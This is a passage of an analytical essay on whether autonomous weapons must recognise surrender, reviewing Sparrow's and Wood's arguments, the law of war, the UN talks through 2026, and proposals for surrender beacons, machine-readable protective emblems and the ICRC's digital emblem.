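These restrictions would keep autonomous weapons out of many of the roles armies want them for, so Sparrow asks whether it can ever be right to use one that cannot reliably recognise surrender. He thinks it can if the weapon is on a *tight leash*, which means that little time passes between launch and strike and a person can already see the few targets it might choose between.

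Sparrow's main example is a torpedo. The US Navy's Mk 48 might run for as long as 40 minutes at maximum range, and the target ship's crew could surrender in that time. If the torpedo sank them anyway, Sparrow says, it would be a tragedy but not a war crime, provided that at launch the ship was a legitimate target and had shown no sign of surrendering. The torpedo does not have to recognise surrender because the person who fired it has already checked. A Ukrainian attack drone that locks on to a target a few seconds before impact leaves much less time in which a surrender could be missed, as long as its operator looked for signs of surrender before lock-on.

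A weapon is on a *long leash* if it travels or waits for a long time before striking, or perhaps if it has much freedom to choose its targets. Sparrow imagines an underwater vehicle that hunts all military shipping across a wide area. It might sink a ship that nobody had seen when the vehicle set out and whose crew had surrendered that morning. He writes that such a system might strike a target "months later".

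Whether anyone has checked the particular target probably matters more than how long the weapon has been travelling. A torpedo may run for 40 minutes, and a drone may circle over a trench for just as long, but the crew that fired the torpedo have looked at the ship, while the drone may detect a man who was inside a dugout when it took off.

Sparrow also notes that the danger does not keep growing in proportion to time, because captors eventually take surrendered people away. If surrenders and captures happen at a steady rate:

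surrendered people still exposed = surrenders per day × days each person waits for capture

If two people surrender each day and each waits six hours, an average of 0.5 people are exposed at any moment. If each waits two days, the average is four. A long-leash weapon is therefore especially dangerous where few soldiers follow behind the machines.

A commander could estimate the chance of hitting someone who has surrendered, decide that it is low enough, and accept responsibility. Sparrow sees two objections. First, an attacker may owe reasonable precautions to each person whose life is at risk, and a low average risk does not replace checking whether a particular person has surrendered. Second, the commander may come close to denying quarter, because some people who try to surrender will have no effective way to do so. Whether the second objection succeeds depends on whether the ban on denying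 quarter requires armies to protect the opportunity to surrender or only forbids them to deny it deliberately.

Wood's comparison with artillery is a serious challenge to both objections. He argues that an army may be permitted to send an autonomous drone to clear an enemy trench, within strict limits on area and time, because gunners who shell the trench do not check each soldier either. But unlike a shell, the drone may have a soldier's raised hands in view as it attacks. If an army's duties depended only on what its weapon could do, the army could reduce them by fitting worse cameras.

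Wood does accept that a weapon guaranteed to kill every enemy fighter would amount to a denial of quarter. He therefore thinks autonomous weapons need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are out of the fight, or that armies must use them in ways that don't require this ability, such as for single strikes. This is close to Sparrow's idea of keeping such weapons on a tight leash.

Umbrello and Wood (2021) give another reason for keeping autonomous weapons under close human control. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, they argue that soldiers who have no power to harm anyone can be out of the fight without surrendering. In their example, tanks meet enemy soldiers who have only rifles and no radio. The soldiers are harmless to the tanks, but become legitimate targets if friendly infantry are walking alongside the tanks. Umbrello and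 Wood conclude that commanders must be able to change a weapon's targeting rules as the situation changes, so the weapon must stay in contact. Few armies would accept the example, and in a 2025 article Wood calls the view that any defenceless enemy is protected "arguably incorrect".

Mines are an ambiguous precedent for weapons on a long leash. The Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, and a 1907 treaty bans free-floating naval contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour. Anti-tank mines and tethered naval mines remain lawful, although they cannot recognise surrender. Sparrow is undecided about weapons on a long leash. He thinks using one might be acceptable if the risk were low enough, but it still seems wrong to him to launch something that could strike months later whether or not its target had surrendered.

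### Who attacks the person who has surrendered?

At the end of the paper, Sparrow connects the leash to a dispute about responsibility. If an autonomous weapon is simply a weapon, like a torpedo, the person who launches it is responsible for what it hits. Sparrow thinks it is then natural to say that this person has attacked everything the weapon might hit. Suppose there are *n* soldiers within its targeting criteria, and each has an independent probability *s* of surrendering while it is active. The chance that at least one of them surrenders is:

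chance = 1 − (1 − s)^n

If *s* is 1%, the chance is about 5% for 5 soldiers and 87% for 200. The formula does not include how well the weapon recognises surrender. On this view, a commander who launches a weapon with many possible targets will probably "attack" someone who has surrendered, even if the weapon spares that person.

The commander could escape this result if the machine counted as a *platform*, like a warship or an aircraft, which launches its own attacks. But a machine cannot take moral responsibility, so perhaps nobody is responsible for the death of a particular person who had surrendered. Critics of autonomous weapons usually present this "responsibility gap" as an objection to them. Sparrow unexpectedly finds that people who want to use the weapons with little human supervision may need the gap to exist.

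Sparrow's argument depends on the doubtful premise that everyone a weapon might hit is already under attack. A soldier ordered to shoot armed men in a forest has not attacked those he spares because they surrender. Wood offers a simpler account in which machines carry out processes and only people attack. On this account, the commander attacks a military objective by launching the weapon and remains responsible for that choice. This identifies who is responsible without treating every possible target as having been attacked, but it does not settle what the commander owes to someone who surrenders after the launch.

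### What has changed since 2015

Sparrow's claims about perception are now the most dated part of his argument. He wrote that the best computer vision could not reliably recognise objects in real time from a moving machine, in natural light and across different environments. Software now recognises raised hands well at close range, though it still has difficulty with smoke, steep angles and injuries. His prediction that machines would struggle with context for decades also looks less likely to hold now that models can describe a whole scene, although the older ones often chose the wrong response.

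Sparrow also thought that armies would have little reason to build autonomous weapons that attacked only other unmanned systems. That made sense when such targets were few. Drones now fight ground robots in Ukraine, so a weapon of this kind would have many targets there and would rarely need to recognise surrender.

Sparrow's objection to relying on human approval also depends on technology, but it has held up better because jamming still cuts the links between operators and drones.

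Other parts of the argument would hold even if the software were much better. A convincing feigned surrender may look exactly like a real one, even to a very good camera. People would still have to decide how many mistakes are acceptable, and whether a low average error rate is enough for the person at risk. In a follow-up paper, *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow argued that autonomous targeting is ethically troubling even in the restricted settings where the case for it is strongest, for reasons that do not depend on its results. If he is right, the objection would apply even to a machine that recognised every surrender.

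## What military law and the UN talks ask of autonomous weapons

The law of war places duties on people and states, not on machines. Article 41 forbids an attack on a soldier who has clearly surrendered, but it does not require a torpedo or a drone to be able to recognise his surrender. Lawyers therefore ask whether an autonomous weapon must itself recognise surrender, or whether its users must ensure, by whatever means, that it does not attack anyone who is surrendering.

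Both sides of the debate hold that the legal duty falls on the people who use the weapon. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that people must decide whether an attack is lawful and cannot hand that judgement to a machine. Nathan Wood, who opposes a ban, argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the law regulates how weapons are used, not the technology itself. The ICRC thinks users can almost never meet the duty with an autonomous weapon that targets people, while Wood thinks they often can.

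Militaries can meet the duty not to attack people who surrender by using software that recognises raised hands, or through Sparrow's workarounds, such as requiring an operator's approval or setting strict limits on the weapon's autonomy.

### When the attack begins

A rifleman shoots almost as soon as he decides to, but an autonomous weapon may strike hours after a commander activates it. Lawyers disagree about whether the attack begins at activation or when the weapon selects a target. The ICRC argues for activation, because that is the last point when a person is certain to be able to make the legal judgement. It cites a 1996 treaty on landmines, which applies several rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine.

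Suppose a commander activates a drone at 9 a.m. to patrol a trench line until noon. In the ICRC's view, the commander must judge at 9 a.m. whether every strike the drone might make in those three hours would be lawful. That includes a strike on a soldier who is asleep in a dugout at 9 and comes out with his hands up at 11. The ICRC limits this duty to reasonably foreseeable changes in circumstances, but the Ukrainian cases show that surrender under drone attack is foreseeable.

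### Precautions under Article 57

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and to choose weapons and tactics that minimise harm to civilians. "Feasible" means practically possible, taking account of both military and humanitarian considerations. Attackers must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful. They must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.

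Most of Article 57 protects civilians, and nothing in it requires an attacker to warn enemy soldiers or to choose the weapon least likely to hurt them. But the duty to verify also requires attackers to check that the Protocol does not prohibit the attack. Because Article 41 prohibits attacks on people who have surrendered, attackers must look for signs of surrender as far as they feasibly can.

The duty to call off an attack is harder to apply to a machine. If a drone's camera films a man raising his hands but nobody is watching the video, his surrender is not apparent to anyone. If the duty is read narrowly, an army could avoid it by not watching. The ICRC wants designers to prevent this by letting users monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time. It says a weapon that users cannot monitor and deactivate in this way should destroy or disable itself, and should have a backup that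 switches it off once it no longer serves its purpose.

The ICRC adds that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an army from a precaution that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If a remotely operated drone could do the same job with an operator watching, the army may have to use the drone. The ICRC makes this point about civilians, and whether it also applies to surrendering soldiers is unsettled. If it does, an army could not reduce its duties by fitting its weapons with worse cameras. The argument would help surrendering soldiers least where jamming prevents remote control, which is also where armies have most reason to want autonomous weapons.

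### Weapons review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the treaty to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. They must do this when they study, develop, acquire or adopt the weapon. In this review, they consider the weapon's normal or expected use, so they must be able to predict how it will behave.

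A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. A drone that cannot recognise surrender might still pass this part of the review if it reliably hits enemy soldiers in an area without civilians. The reviewer would also have to consider Article 41, and could limit approval to certain uses, such as attacks that an operator watches throughout. To decide which uses to allow, the reviewer would need to know how often the drone misses a surrender in realistic conditions, but nobody has published such figures.

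According to the ICRC, a state must review a weapon again if a modification changes how it selects or attacks targets. The gesture software that Pandey and colleagues tested shows why. Retraining made it much better in clear air but worse in thick fog, and a reviewer who saw only the clear-air results would have approved the update. Software that keeps learning during an attack is even harder to review, because the weapon that strikes may no longer behave like the one the reviewer examined.

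### The case for relying on existing law

Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, set out the best-known legal case against a ban in *Out of the Loop* (2013). They accept that some autonomous weapons would be unlawful in themselves, but argue that others would be unlawful only if someone misused them. They call a complete ban "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense".

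Opponents of a ban give military reasons for autonomous weapons that include jamming, the speed of combat and staffing. By one estimate, a single Predator drone needs at least 55 people. They also warn that a ban could rule out weapons that would harm fewer civilians than existing ones. In 2013 they also argued that a ban was premature because no fully autonomous weapon had got beyond the design stage, but that argument is now out of date.

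Wood applies the same approach to particular targets. An autonomous anti-tank weapon might mistake a civilian construction vehicle for a tank. In Wood's view, that risk makes it unlawful to use the weapon in some places, but not everywhere.

For people who are out of the fight, Wood relies on the Rendulic Rule, under which a court judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they acted. The rule is named after Lothar Rendulic, a German general whom an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted of one charge because he had acted on an honest but mistaken view of the situation. An infantryman clearing a trench may have to recognise that a wounded man is out of the fight because he can hear him scream, but a helicopter crew or a gunner kilometres away usually can't hear him. Wood concludes that a method of attack does not become illegal just because it makes an enemy's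 condition hard to determine.

By this reasoning, an army may lawfully use a weapon that cannot recognise surrender if the people it targets are unlikely to surrender. A strike on a gun crew that is firing might qualify. Using the same weapon against a trench would be unlawful if the defenders had started to come out with their hands up.

The Rendulic Rule supports this conclusion less well than it first appears to, because a commander who sends a drone without a video link has helped decide what information will be available. The drone may also be as close to the wounded man as the infantryman is, with a camera pointed at him. Wood says that attackers must either be able to recognise incapacitated enemies or use weapons that attack only people who are clearly not incapacitated. Taken literally, this would forbid an autonomous drone to attack any soldier lying still, a much stricter limit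 than Wood places on gunners.

### The case for banning weapons that target people

Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. In their reply, Schmitt and Thurnher quote the report's claim that these weapons would be "unable to meet legal standards" and would also weaken non-legal safeguards for civilians. Human Rights Watch has since called for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and regulate all others.

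In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) takes a similar position. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those that target people, but its aim is "not to ban all autonomous weapons". Armies could use the others only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, and only within limits on area, duration and number of strikes.

Surrender is central to the ICRC's argument about using autonomous weapons against people. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever matches its *target profile*, a general description such as a shape or a heat signature. Because signals of surrender vary and depend on context, a profile is unlikely to cover them all. A soldier can also go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. The ICRC therefore finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which forces could use these weapons against people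 without a significant risk of breaking the law.

It adds that using these weapons in swarms or otherwise on a large scale could amount to a denial of quarter. Sparrow raises the same concern about weapons that operate with little human supervision.

The ICRC's example of an ambiguous gesture is less persuasive. A weapon might confuse a soldier who is laying down a rifle with one who is about to raise it and fire, but so might a person, as the dispute over Tamás Kaszás's pistol in Hungary shows. The ICRC claims that only humans can reliably assess such situations, but the soldiers who killed the three hostages in Shejaiya misjudged theirs. The more important difference is that a soldier looks at the particular person before firing, while the user of an autonomous weapon approves a type of target without knowing whom the weapon will strike.

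The ICRC cites landmines as a precedent. States first restricted them in 1980 and 1996, and most agreed in 1997 to the Ottawa Convention, which bans only anti-personnel mines. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle. The ICRC thinks a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would also work best if states adopted it before anyone develops them. There may be little time left to do that if Ukraine's 2023 claims about its drones are accurate.

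### How each side can answer the other

Opponents of a ban can reply that ambiguity is a reason to limit how armies use a weapon, not to prohibit it. They can point to Wood's comparison with gunners who shell a trench. If machines ever became better than soldiers at sparing people, as Arkin hopes, a ban would also lead to more deaths.

Supporters of a rule against targeting people can answer that gunners choose the place and time of a strike and can stop when an observer reports white flags, while the user of an autonomous weapon may know neither the place nor the time. They can also point out that states disagree about what existing law requires of these weapons, and that their rule would be much easier to apply than judging, for each use, how likely the enemy is to surrender. Neither side says how likely surrender must be before it becomes unlawful to use a weapon that cannot recognise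 it. This is as hard to settle in law as Sparrow's standards of reliability are in ethics.

The ICRC's proposed ban would also leave some surrendering people exposed. It would still allow an autonomous weapon to attack a tank, although the crew might have turned the gun away and begun to climb out. It would not cover a drone that locks on to a person an operator has chosen, because the ICRC does not count this as autonomous targeting. A man who raises his hands after the drone locks on would have to rely on the existing rules.

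### Leaving out surrender recognition

In a minor proposal, *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems* (Nardacci, 2026) argues that if an army could give a system the ability to recognise surrender but chooses not to, that choice could affect a commander's legal responsibility. Giovanni Nardacci founded the Human Flag Association, which submitted a working paper to the UN talks in 2026, according to a document list from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

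Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable measures to prevent them. Nardacci suggests that requiring autonomous weapons to recognize surrender, where technically achievable, might be one of those measures. He does not claim that current law requires this or that the recognition must be perfect.

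One of his examples is a surveillance drone whose software detects only threats. A fighter stops and raises his hands, but the software reports him as still in the threat zone, and an operator relying on that report approves a strike. A ban on autonomous weapons would not apply because a person made the decision, even though the software had left out the most important fact, that the fighter had raised his hands.

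Nardacci proposes calling a technology "achievable" only if, among other things, someone has demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment. By that test, surrender recognition may not yet be achievable, since the published trials used volunteers at close range. A drawback of the test is that an army that never tried to build such a prototype could keep saying the technology was not ready.

Command responsibility usually requires that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one. An operator who did not know that the man had surrendered probably lacked the knowledge that the war crime requires. Nardacci also cites Article 28 of Additional Protocol I, but that article deals with medical aircraft. The treaty covers commanders in Articles 86 and 87, though he is right that Article 28 of the International Criminal Court's statute covers them. His argument is more useful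 as advice for Article 36 reviewers, who could ask why a system that can detect a rifle cannot report that its owner has dropped it.

### The US directive

The United States sets its own policy in Defense Department Directive 3000.09. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, draft dated November 2026) takes the American definition from the directive's 2023 version. Under this definition, which is the usual one, a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is supervising it and can override it.

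The 2023 directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve a weapon of this kind before development and again before fielding. The word "appropriate" is flexible enough to cover a commander who chooses the area and the hours and then lets the weapon work alone, or an operator who watches every strike, which would be much safer for someone trying to surrender.

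In 2013, Schmitt and Thurnher reported that the department had no plans for lethal autonomous weapons except supervised ones to defend crewed vehicles or bases. They expected that to change as the technology improved.

### What the UN talks have produced

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that also bans blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement.

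The December 2025 working draft from the UN talks, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), called for limits on the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements. It also required that the weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner" or have a way to destroy or disable themselves. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the draft under discussion in March proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" as a way to comply with the law.

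The next main version came in July 2026, and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes it in detail. The July text prohibited the use of weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit. It also required human judgement and control, realistic testing, and adequate reliability in identifying, selecting and attacking targets. But it did not ban weapons that target people, and the drafters had removed an earlier provision restricting attacks to objects that are military by nature.

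The ICRC asked the group to restore that restriction and add a ban on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The proposed ban would protect people surrendering on foot, though it does not mention surrender. A machine would not need to recognise their surrender, because it could not lawfully select any person as a target.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. Lundgren and Wood quote its definition, which covers systems that can, without an operator's intervention, identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". They object that the definition includes many weapons built to attack only equipment, since falling debris from an intercepted missile can kill someone.

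States reached consensus on the text but disagreed about what it meant. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye says that the references to human judgement and control "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. On that reading, a commander could comply with the text even if no one was watching when a soldier raised his hands to surrender.

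In August the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called for a binding treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, as JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports. The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons.

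The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will decide after the drafting whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the decision a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

In August, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 130 countries that had at some point backed a binding treaty, which must include some that are not parties to the convention. JURIST reports that at the conference the group counted 98 that supported a treaty or were open to negotiating one. These states could negotiate it outside the convention without consensus, as governments did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States and Russia never joined that ban and would probably stay out of this treaty too,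 so it might not bind the armies whose autonomous weapons a surrendering soldier would be most likely to meet.

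## Surrender beacons and machine-readable protective signs

Some engineers and ethicists want to give people a sign that machines can read more easily than raised hands, because software still struggles to recognise that gesture through smoke or from directly above, and states will spend at least two more years drafting rules on autonomous weapons. A radio code is simpler to detect than a posture because its designers can choose a pattern that nothing else on the battlefield produces. But detecting the code does not show who sent it or whether that person has stopped fighting.

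The four proposals would protect different people and things. A surrender beacon would protect soldiers who give up. The cross-frequency emblem is mainly for hospitals, medical units and the wounded. A proposed humanitarian network would carry messages about many kinds of protected people and places, including people who are surrendering. The ICRC's digital emblem, the most advanced of the four, marks computers and online services that belong to medical and humanitarian bodies, so it would not protect a soldier facing a drone.

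### The surrender beacon

Sparrow considers a version of the surrender beacon in which every military unit would carry a device that sends an internationally agreed signal on an agreed frequency. Switching it on would protect the unit from autonomous weapons. He finds this plausible for aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles, and it would also help them surrender to human forces. He doubts that every infantry unit in the world would carry one, let alone every soldier, and thinks it "wildly implausible" that militias and insurgents could afford them. A beacon would therefore work, at most, in wars between regular armies.

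Sparrow does not say how a weapon would check that a beacon was genuine. If every beacon sends the same public signal, anyone can record it and play it back. Giving each device its own secret code would make forgery harder, but someone would have to issue the codes. A hospital can ask its government to certify it, but a soldier who wants to surrender is often acting against his government's wishes. If that government punishes voluntary surrender, as Russia's does, it could withhold the beacons or cancel their codes. A neutral body could issue the beacons instead if it had a way to get them to soldiers at the front.

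Even an unforgeable code would prove only that the beacon was genuine. If one man in a trench of twenty switches on a beacon, the weapon still has to determine which of the twenty are surrendering. The white flag at Goose Green raised the same problem.

Armies already jam many radio frequencies at the front, and a commander could jam a surrender beacon's frequency on purpose to stop his own troops from surrendering. A weapon that keeps attacking when the frequency is jammed may kill people with working beacons, but if it is designed to stop, anyone with a jammer can halt its attack.

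A beacon also reveals its carrier's position, since both armies can trace a radio signal. This is a serious drawback for a soldier whose own side may shoot deserters. A device that stayed silent until a nearby drone queried it would be safer than one that broadcast constantly, but the soldier's own side could fly drones that sent the same query.

There appears to be no international agreement on a surrender beacon in 2026. The Human Flag Association, founded by Giovanni Nardacci, runs a small initiative with a similar aim. Its *HF SIGNAL 01* (2025) proposes a "universal, non-hostile signal" that would make surrender recognisable to armed drones and other automated systems. The group's website offers an official symbol to download and describes it as a way to recognise surrender by civilians, which is odd because civilians are protected without surrendering. The symbol could help only if armies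 programmed their weapons to detect it.

### Would raised hands still count?

Sparrow objects that beacons would solve the problem only if they became the sole way to surrender to an autonomous weapon. As long as raised hands and white flags also count, the weapon still has to recognise them. If they stop counting, a soldier whose beacon is lost or has a flat battery cannot surrender to the machine.

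The obvious reply is that a beacon can be an additional signal. An invented example shows what this would achieve. Suppose that a weapon's camera recognises 70% of surrenders, that half of surrendering soldiers have a working beacon, and that the weapon receives 90% of beacon signals. If failures of the camera and the radio are independent, it would miss the following shares of surrenders:

| What the weapon accepts | Soldiers with a beacon | Soldiers without one | Everyone |
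|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures only | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Gestures or a beacon | 3% | 30% | 16.5% |
| A beacon only | 10% | 100% | 55% |

The beacon nearly halves missed surrenders when it is added to other signals, but using it as the only signal is much worse than having no beacons at all. Sparrow is still right that the extra beacon does not solve the whole problem, because soldiers without one are as exposed as before.

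The law protects anyone who clearly surrenders and, as the DCAF guide points out, prescribes no particular method. Armies could therefore accept beacons as an additional signal without changing any treaty, but they would still have to accept raised hands.

Beacons could still weaken the older signals in practice. Suppose an operator puts the odds that a man with raised hands is surrendering at 4 to 1. If nine in ten people who surrender use a beacon, and this man has none, the same reasoning lowers those odds to 0.4 to 1, a probability of about 29%. Software that combined the two signals would make the same adjustment unless its designers prevented it. The poorest and worst-equipped soldiers would then find it harder to surrender than before beacons existed.

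Sparrow leaves open whether a beacon-only rule could ever be acceptable. Deploying a weapon that might attack people who are plainly surrendering in a way the machine cannot recognise looks close to denying quarter. But no policy can guarantee that every attempt to surrender succeeds. He writes that one might argue designers would meet their obligations if the weapon could recognise beacons and a rule required all units to carry them. That argument is weak when applied to a militia that has no beacons and never agreed to the rule.

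### The cross-frequency emblem

A red cross on a roof is of little use if the approaching missile finds its way by radar. Hinck and colleagues want to repeat the emblem in several parts of the radio and light spectrum so that at least some of a weapon's sensors can detect it. For a hospital or a field dressing station, their procedure would work like this:

1. The building sends out a radar signal, which the weapon receives.
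2. The weapon works out where the signal comes from, using GPS to establish its own position.
3. It asks a database whether a protected facility is registered there.
4. It sends a radio query to an RFID tag on the building. RFID tags are small chips that reply when a reader contacts them, like those in door passes.
5. If the tag replies, the weapon breaks off its attack and leaves the area.

A signal's range limits how much time the weapon has to respond. The ranges below are rough estimates by Hinck and colleagues, and the times are how long a weapon would take to cover each distance.

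| Signal | Range | Drone at 100 km/h | Missile at 900 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-band radar beacon | 100 km | 1 hour | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| Long-range RFID tag | 2 km | 72 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Wi-Fi or a printed sign | 100 m | 3.6 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

Ordinary RFID tags work only over a few metres, so a missile might detect a hospital's radar beacon from far away but receive the final confirmation from the tag only seconds before impact, or not at all.

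Hinck and colleagues would authenticate the emblem with digital certificates, the signed files that let a web browser check that a site is genuine. A certificate takes up one to two kilobytes, while a passive RFID tag holds about one, so engineers would have to shrink the certificate. The researchers prefer a central issuer such as the ICRC to a blockchain, a shared record that many parties keep and check, because warring states would be unlikely to agree on the rules for running one. The issuer could cancel a misused certificate, or all the certificates of a side that cheats. Cancelling them all would deter abuse, but it would also remove the sign from that side's honest hospitals, which would still be entitled to protection.

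Hinck and colleagues accept that jamming the radar signal would leave a hospital exposed. If the weapon cannot reach the database, they suggest consulting a human operator, but that also requires a working link. The emblem reveals the building's position by design, which matters far more for medics hiding in a cellar near the front than for a city hospital already marked on maps. Armies would have to fit older weapons with new sensors or retire them. A state could also disable the feature and blame a software fault.

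Wounded and surrendering soldiers cannot carry radar beacons, so the paper proposes tagging weapons instead. Manufacturers would put RFID tags on all portable weapons, and an autonomous weapon would not attack anyone without a tag. A soldier could then protect himself by moving away from his rifle, without needing a device, battery or gesture. This is the only one of these schemes that protects people without a sign by default.

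For the same reason, the scheme would be very easy to cheat. A fighter could pull off the tag or wrap it in foil, and the machine would treat him as protected while he still had a rifle. It would do the same for anyone carrying one of the untagged rifles already in circulation. Armies would also have to agree to fit their soldiers with tags that the enemy could use to find them. Hinck and colleagues acknowledge that all nations would have to take part, which makes the scheme hard to imagine in any war.

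A later journal version, *A next generation protective emblem*, also presents the emblem as a suggestion. The emblem appears to remain a research proposal, with no treaty or technical standard supporting it.

### A network for humanitarian messages

Devitt and colleagues propose a communications network called PAUSE (Protected Assurance Understanding Situation and Entities) instead of a single sign. Armies, aid organisations and civilians would report the positions of hospitals, aid convoys, civilians and people who wish to surrender. Software would combine the reports, giving more weight to reliable sources and to sources that are independent of one another. Each army would decide for itself whom to trust and how to respond.

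The messages would use Whiteflag, an open protocol that stores them on a blockchain. Senders can prove their identity, encrypt a message so that only chosen parties can read it, and later prove that they sent it. By 2018, Whiteflag had reached level 5 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, meaning it worked in tests but still needed trials in realistic operations. A June 2026 draft on digital emblems describes it as a system that identifies several kinds of civilian infrastructure.

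A surrendering soldier might use a radio beacon or send a text message. Devitt and colleagues suggest that this could have saved Iraqi lives in the 1991 Gulf War. It might have, but some Iraqi units were so cut off that they did not hear about the cease-fire, and a message would also have had to reach the right American tank crew in time. Delays could be a problem today too if surrenders were recorded on a blockchain. Ethereum adds a new block about every 12 seconds, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 330 metres in that time.

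Local copies of the record would survive a jammed or broken connection and update once the connection returned. This would preserve evidence, but it would not help a man who needed the drone to stop while the connection was down. Sending a text can also reveal a phone's position. A permanent record is useful to a court, but it could harm a soldier who goes home in a prisoner exchange if his government learns from it that he surrendered willingly. Encrypting the record would protect him only as long as nobody gave away the key.

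People outside the network would depend on other reports about them, or on the weapon's own sensors. Devitt and colleagues propose adding a kind of software they call "MinAI", which can veto an attack but never start one. It would look for protective symbols, beacons and basic signs of surrender. They illustrate it with pictures from Australian trials in which software labelled a white flag, raised hands and a rifle lying apart from its owner, but they give no error rates.

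A network also cannot ensure that its information reaches the person about to fire. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, although the organization had reported the hospital's location and the site was on the US no-strike list. The crew were supporting ground troops at short notice, when such lists are hardest to consult.

PAUSE remains a concept. The closest real project in the paper was the Human Security Information System, which the US Agency for International Development was developing to protect civilians by sending data on hospitals and other civilian sites directly to military systems. It was not designed for soldiers who surrender. The US government has since closed the agency, and it is unclear whether anyone has continued the work.

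### The ICRC's digital emblem

The digital emblem is the only one of the four with a prototype, a standards process and a large organisation behind it. It has a different purpose, which is to show military hackers that a server belongs to a hospital. The ICRC chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM) after nearly four years of consultations, according to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*.

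*ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026) describes an emblem as a small file that lists protected domain names or internet addresses, with a start and an expiry date. Its example emblem lasts about 31 days. The organisation that runs the service signs the file cryptographically. An authority, such as a state, signs a second file, called an endorsement, to confirm that the organisation may use the emblem. The attacker's software checks the signatures and grades the emblem, from unsigned up to endorsed by an authority that the attacker trusts. Each side chooses which authorities to trust, so no central body has to approve every hospital.

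The emblem can be sent through the internet's ordinary address system, among other channels. If the network is down, a remote attacker may be unable to fetch the emblem, but may also be unable to reach the server. The emblem shows everyone, including people who want to attack hospitals, which systems belong to a hospital, though it does not broadcast a geographical position. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires that owners be able to remove the emblem. This working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, lists possible uses ranging from diplomatic pouches to wooden pallets, but does not include surrender.

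Liskij, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out in *Oblivious Digital Tokens* that a dishonest army could also cheat by giving a military computer the address of a protected one, or by routing its military traffic through a hospital's machine. They propose that a secure area of the protected computer's processor issue a fresh proof with each encrypted connection. An attacker who has already planted a program on a computer can then check whether the proof comes from that same machine. The check adds about 144 milliseconds to each connection. A surrender beacon would need a similar link to a person, because otherwise a gun crew could protect their howitzer by hanging a beacon on it.

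The ICRC showed a prototype digital emblem at CERN in Geneva on 9 July 2026, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*. Several national Red Cross societies had tested it, and further tests will take several years. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, began two studies of the subject in December 2025, and its *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems* gives January 2028 as the date for one of the resulting reports. States would also have to add the emblem to the law of war, by amending an annex to Additional Protocol I or negotiating a new protocol. That annex already defines a flashing blue light for medical aircraft, which shows that states can agree on technical signs.

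Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* stresses that the emblem creates no new legal protections. A hospital without it has the same legal protection but is harder to recognise.

### Why fighters would copy a free sign

A sign that reliably stops a weapon is useful to everyone the weapon might attack, including people who do not intend to surrender. Economists study such problems with *signalling games*, in which one player knows something the other does not and can send a signal about it. Here a soldier knows whether he has surrendered, and the weapon's commander decides how the weapon responds to the sign.

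Suppose that a weapon threatens 100 soldiers, of whom 10 want to surrender and 90 want to escape and fight again. The weapon attacks everyone who does not show the sign. If it halts for a share *h* of those who do, a fighter gains by copying the sign when:

h × value of escaping > cost of showing the sign

If the sign is free, fighters benefit from copying it as long as the weapon ever halts for it. All 90 fighters then copy it, so only 10 of the 100 signs are genuine.

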